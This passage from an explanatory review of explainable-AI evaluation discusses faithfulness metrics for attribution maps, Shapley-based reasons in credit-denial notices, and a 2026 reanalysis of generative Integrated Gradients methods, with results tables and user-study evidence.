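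Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that people have only partly specified. An attribution map can be read as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of features, or a set of features that is enough to support the decision. They reject the idea that researchers hold rival concepts of faithfulness, since all eight metrics evaluate a map using the model's outputs. But their framework includes only metrics of that kind. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and the internal measures of Zhang and McMillan, who want to know whether the network reaches its answer in the same way. Rival concepts may therefore still explain some of the disagreement that involves other metrics.

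Differences in what the metrics measure do not excuse every odd result. If a metric ranks random scores above established methods, saying that it measures something else is not enough to defend it.

### Credit-denial notices

A specific use can settle some of the choices. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons. Their method groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and an approved reference applicant, and lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the list of reasons that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation.

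The reference applicant serves the same purpose as a replacement value. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with an applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell people where they fell short of approval. One of the official examples of an acceptable method likewise uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

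How to treat interactions is less clear. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the recent applications. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

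Ranking factors by their individual effects would solve this case but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, because neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave open this choice, what should count as a favourable response, and how to combine the results. Their framework shows a lender or auditor which choices need justification, but it provides only some of the justifications.

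### How the choice of metric affects published comparisons

Researchers usually report a few metrics on which their new attribution method does well. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) reran one group of such comparisons with 15 methods and nine metrics, on three image datasets and two networks.

They examined recent variants of Integrated Gradients, whose standard version gives a score of zero to pixels that match its black reference image. Some newer methods run a generative model backwards to turn the photograph into an image of noise, then integrate along the model's curved path from the noise to the photograph. This changes both the reference input and the path, so any improvement could come from either. By completeness, changing the path alone cannot change the sum of the scores, so it can only move credit between features that interact.

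Kavak and Wachinger used three simplifications to separate the changes. They applied each to two generative models, PixelDiT and an older diffusion model, and ran 48 statistical tests per comparison.

| Simplification | PixelDiT: better / no clear difference / worse | Diffusion model: better / no clear difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line between the same ends, instead of the curved path | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
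| Noise image from another photograph, instead of the photograph's own | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Fresh random noise and a straight line, instead of the full generative method | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

The last row is strong evidence against using a generative model, because random noise doesn't require one. The evidence against curved paths is weaker. With PixelDiT, the curved path did better than the straight line slightly more often than it did worse, and it scored better on monotonicity in all six combinations of dataset and network.

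Some of the average scores show how much a selective report could hide.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Faithfulness estimate | Monotonicity | Top pixel inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.188 | 0.252 | 0.670 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.254 | 0.375 | 0.690 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.158 | 0.203 | 0.709 |
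| Generative path, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.792 |
| One noise reference | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.373 | 0.245 | 0.806 |
| Average over 16 noise references | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.550 | 0.358 | 0.851 |

Plain gradient saliency beats the generative method on insertion but is the worst of all the methods tested on deletion. A paper that reported only monotonicity could present gradient times input as the best method. Measures of location can also mislead. Guided backpropagation put its top pixel inside the object in 84% of cases on ResNet-50, but its maps hardly changed when Kavak and Wachinger used it to explain a different class.

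Among the methods that Kavak and Wachinger could run on both networks, averaging over 16 noise references came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. Broad agreement is better evidence than a win on one or two metrics, but two features of the experiment favour this method. It uses 16 times as many gradient calculations as a single generative path, and they did not average the generative method in the same way. All their masking tests also replace pixels with the dataset's mean colour, which is close to the mid-grey average of the noise. Standard Integrated Gradients starts from black, so part of the gain over it may come from a better match with the test. Integrated Gradients with a mean-colour reference would have been a useful control.

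Kavak and Wachinger also criticise DiffIG, a method that uses a diffusion model to choose its paths. Its developers trained a predictor of the insertion score minus the deletion score, used it to steer the paths, and then reported the same difference as their main result. Zhang and McMillan's maps, optimised for insertion, show how misleading a score can become when a method trains on it, but the effect on DiffIG seems to have been small. Without steering, the method kept 96% to 99% of its best score, and on one dataset the score fell only from 0.639 to 0.633. Most of the improvement came from averaging over many paths, so the main problem with the circular test was that it hid how little the steering contributed.

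### Whether better scores help people

None of these comparisons shows whether a map with better scores is more useful. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, recommends testing this directly by having clinicians do the same task with and without the explanation. A useful explanation should make them more accurate or faster.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen ran a test of this kind in 2021, with photographs from ImageNet and a harder set of dog breeds. Participants saw a network's label for a photograph and decided whether to accept it. Attribution maps helped them no more than similar photographs from the training set did. On the dog breeds, people using the maps did worse than the network alone. Automatic scores for the maps also correlated poorly with how well people and the network performed together.

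More recent evidence comes from counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a higher income on a loan application. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares automatic metrics with people's ratings of such explanations. Most correlations were small and varied between datasets. Combining metrics did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings, and adding more metrics often made the predictions worse. These metrics differ from those used for attribution maps, and the ratings measure what people think of an explanation, not whether it helps them.

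Usefulness depends on the task as well as on faithfulness, so a weak link between faithfulness scores and usefulness is not necessarily a fault in the scores. The owner of the cow classifier could learn from the meadow map that it may fail on beaches, but the map doesn't help someone decide whether a photograph shows a cow, since they can already see the animal. In their small study, Yeh and colleagues asked participants to work out what a network relied on, but they built the two possible answers into the most successful map. A fairer study would set the same kind of task without this advantage and compare several methods whose scores differ widely.
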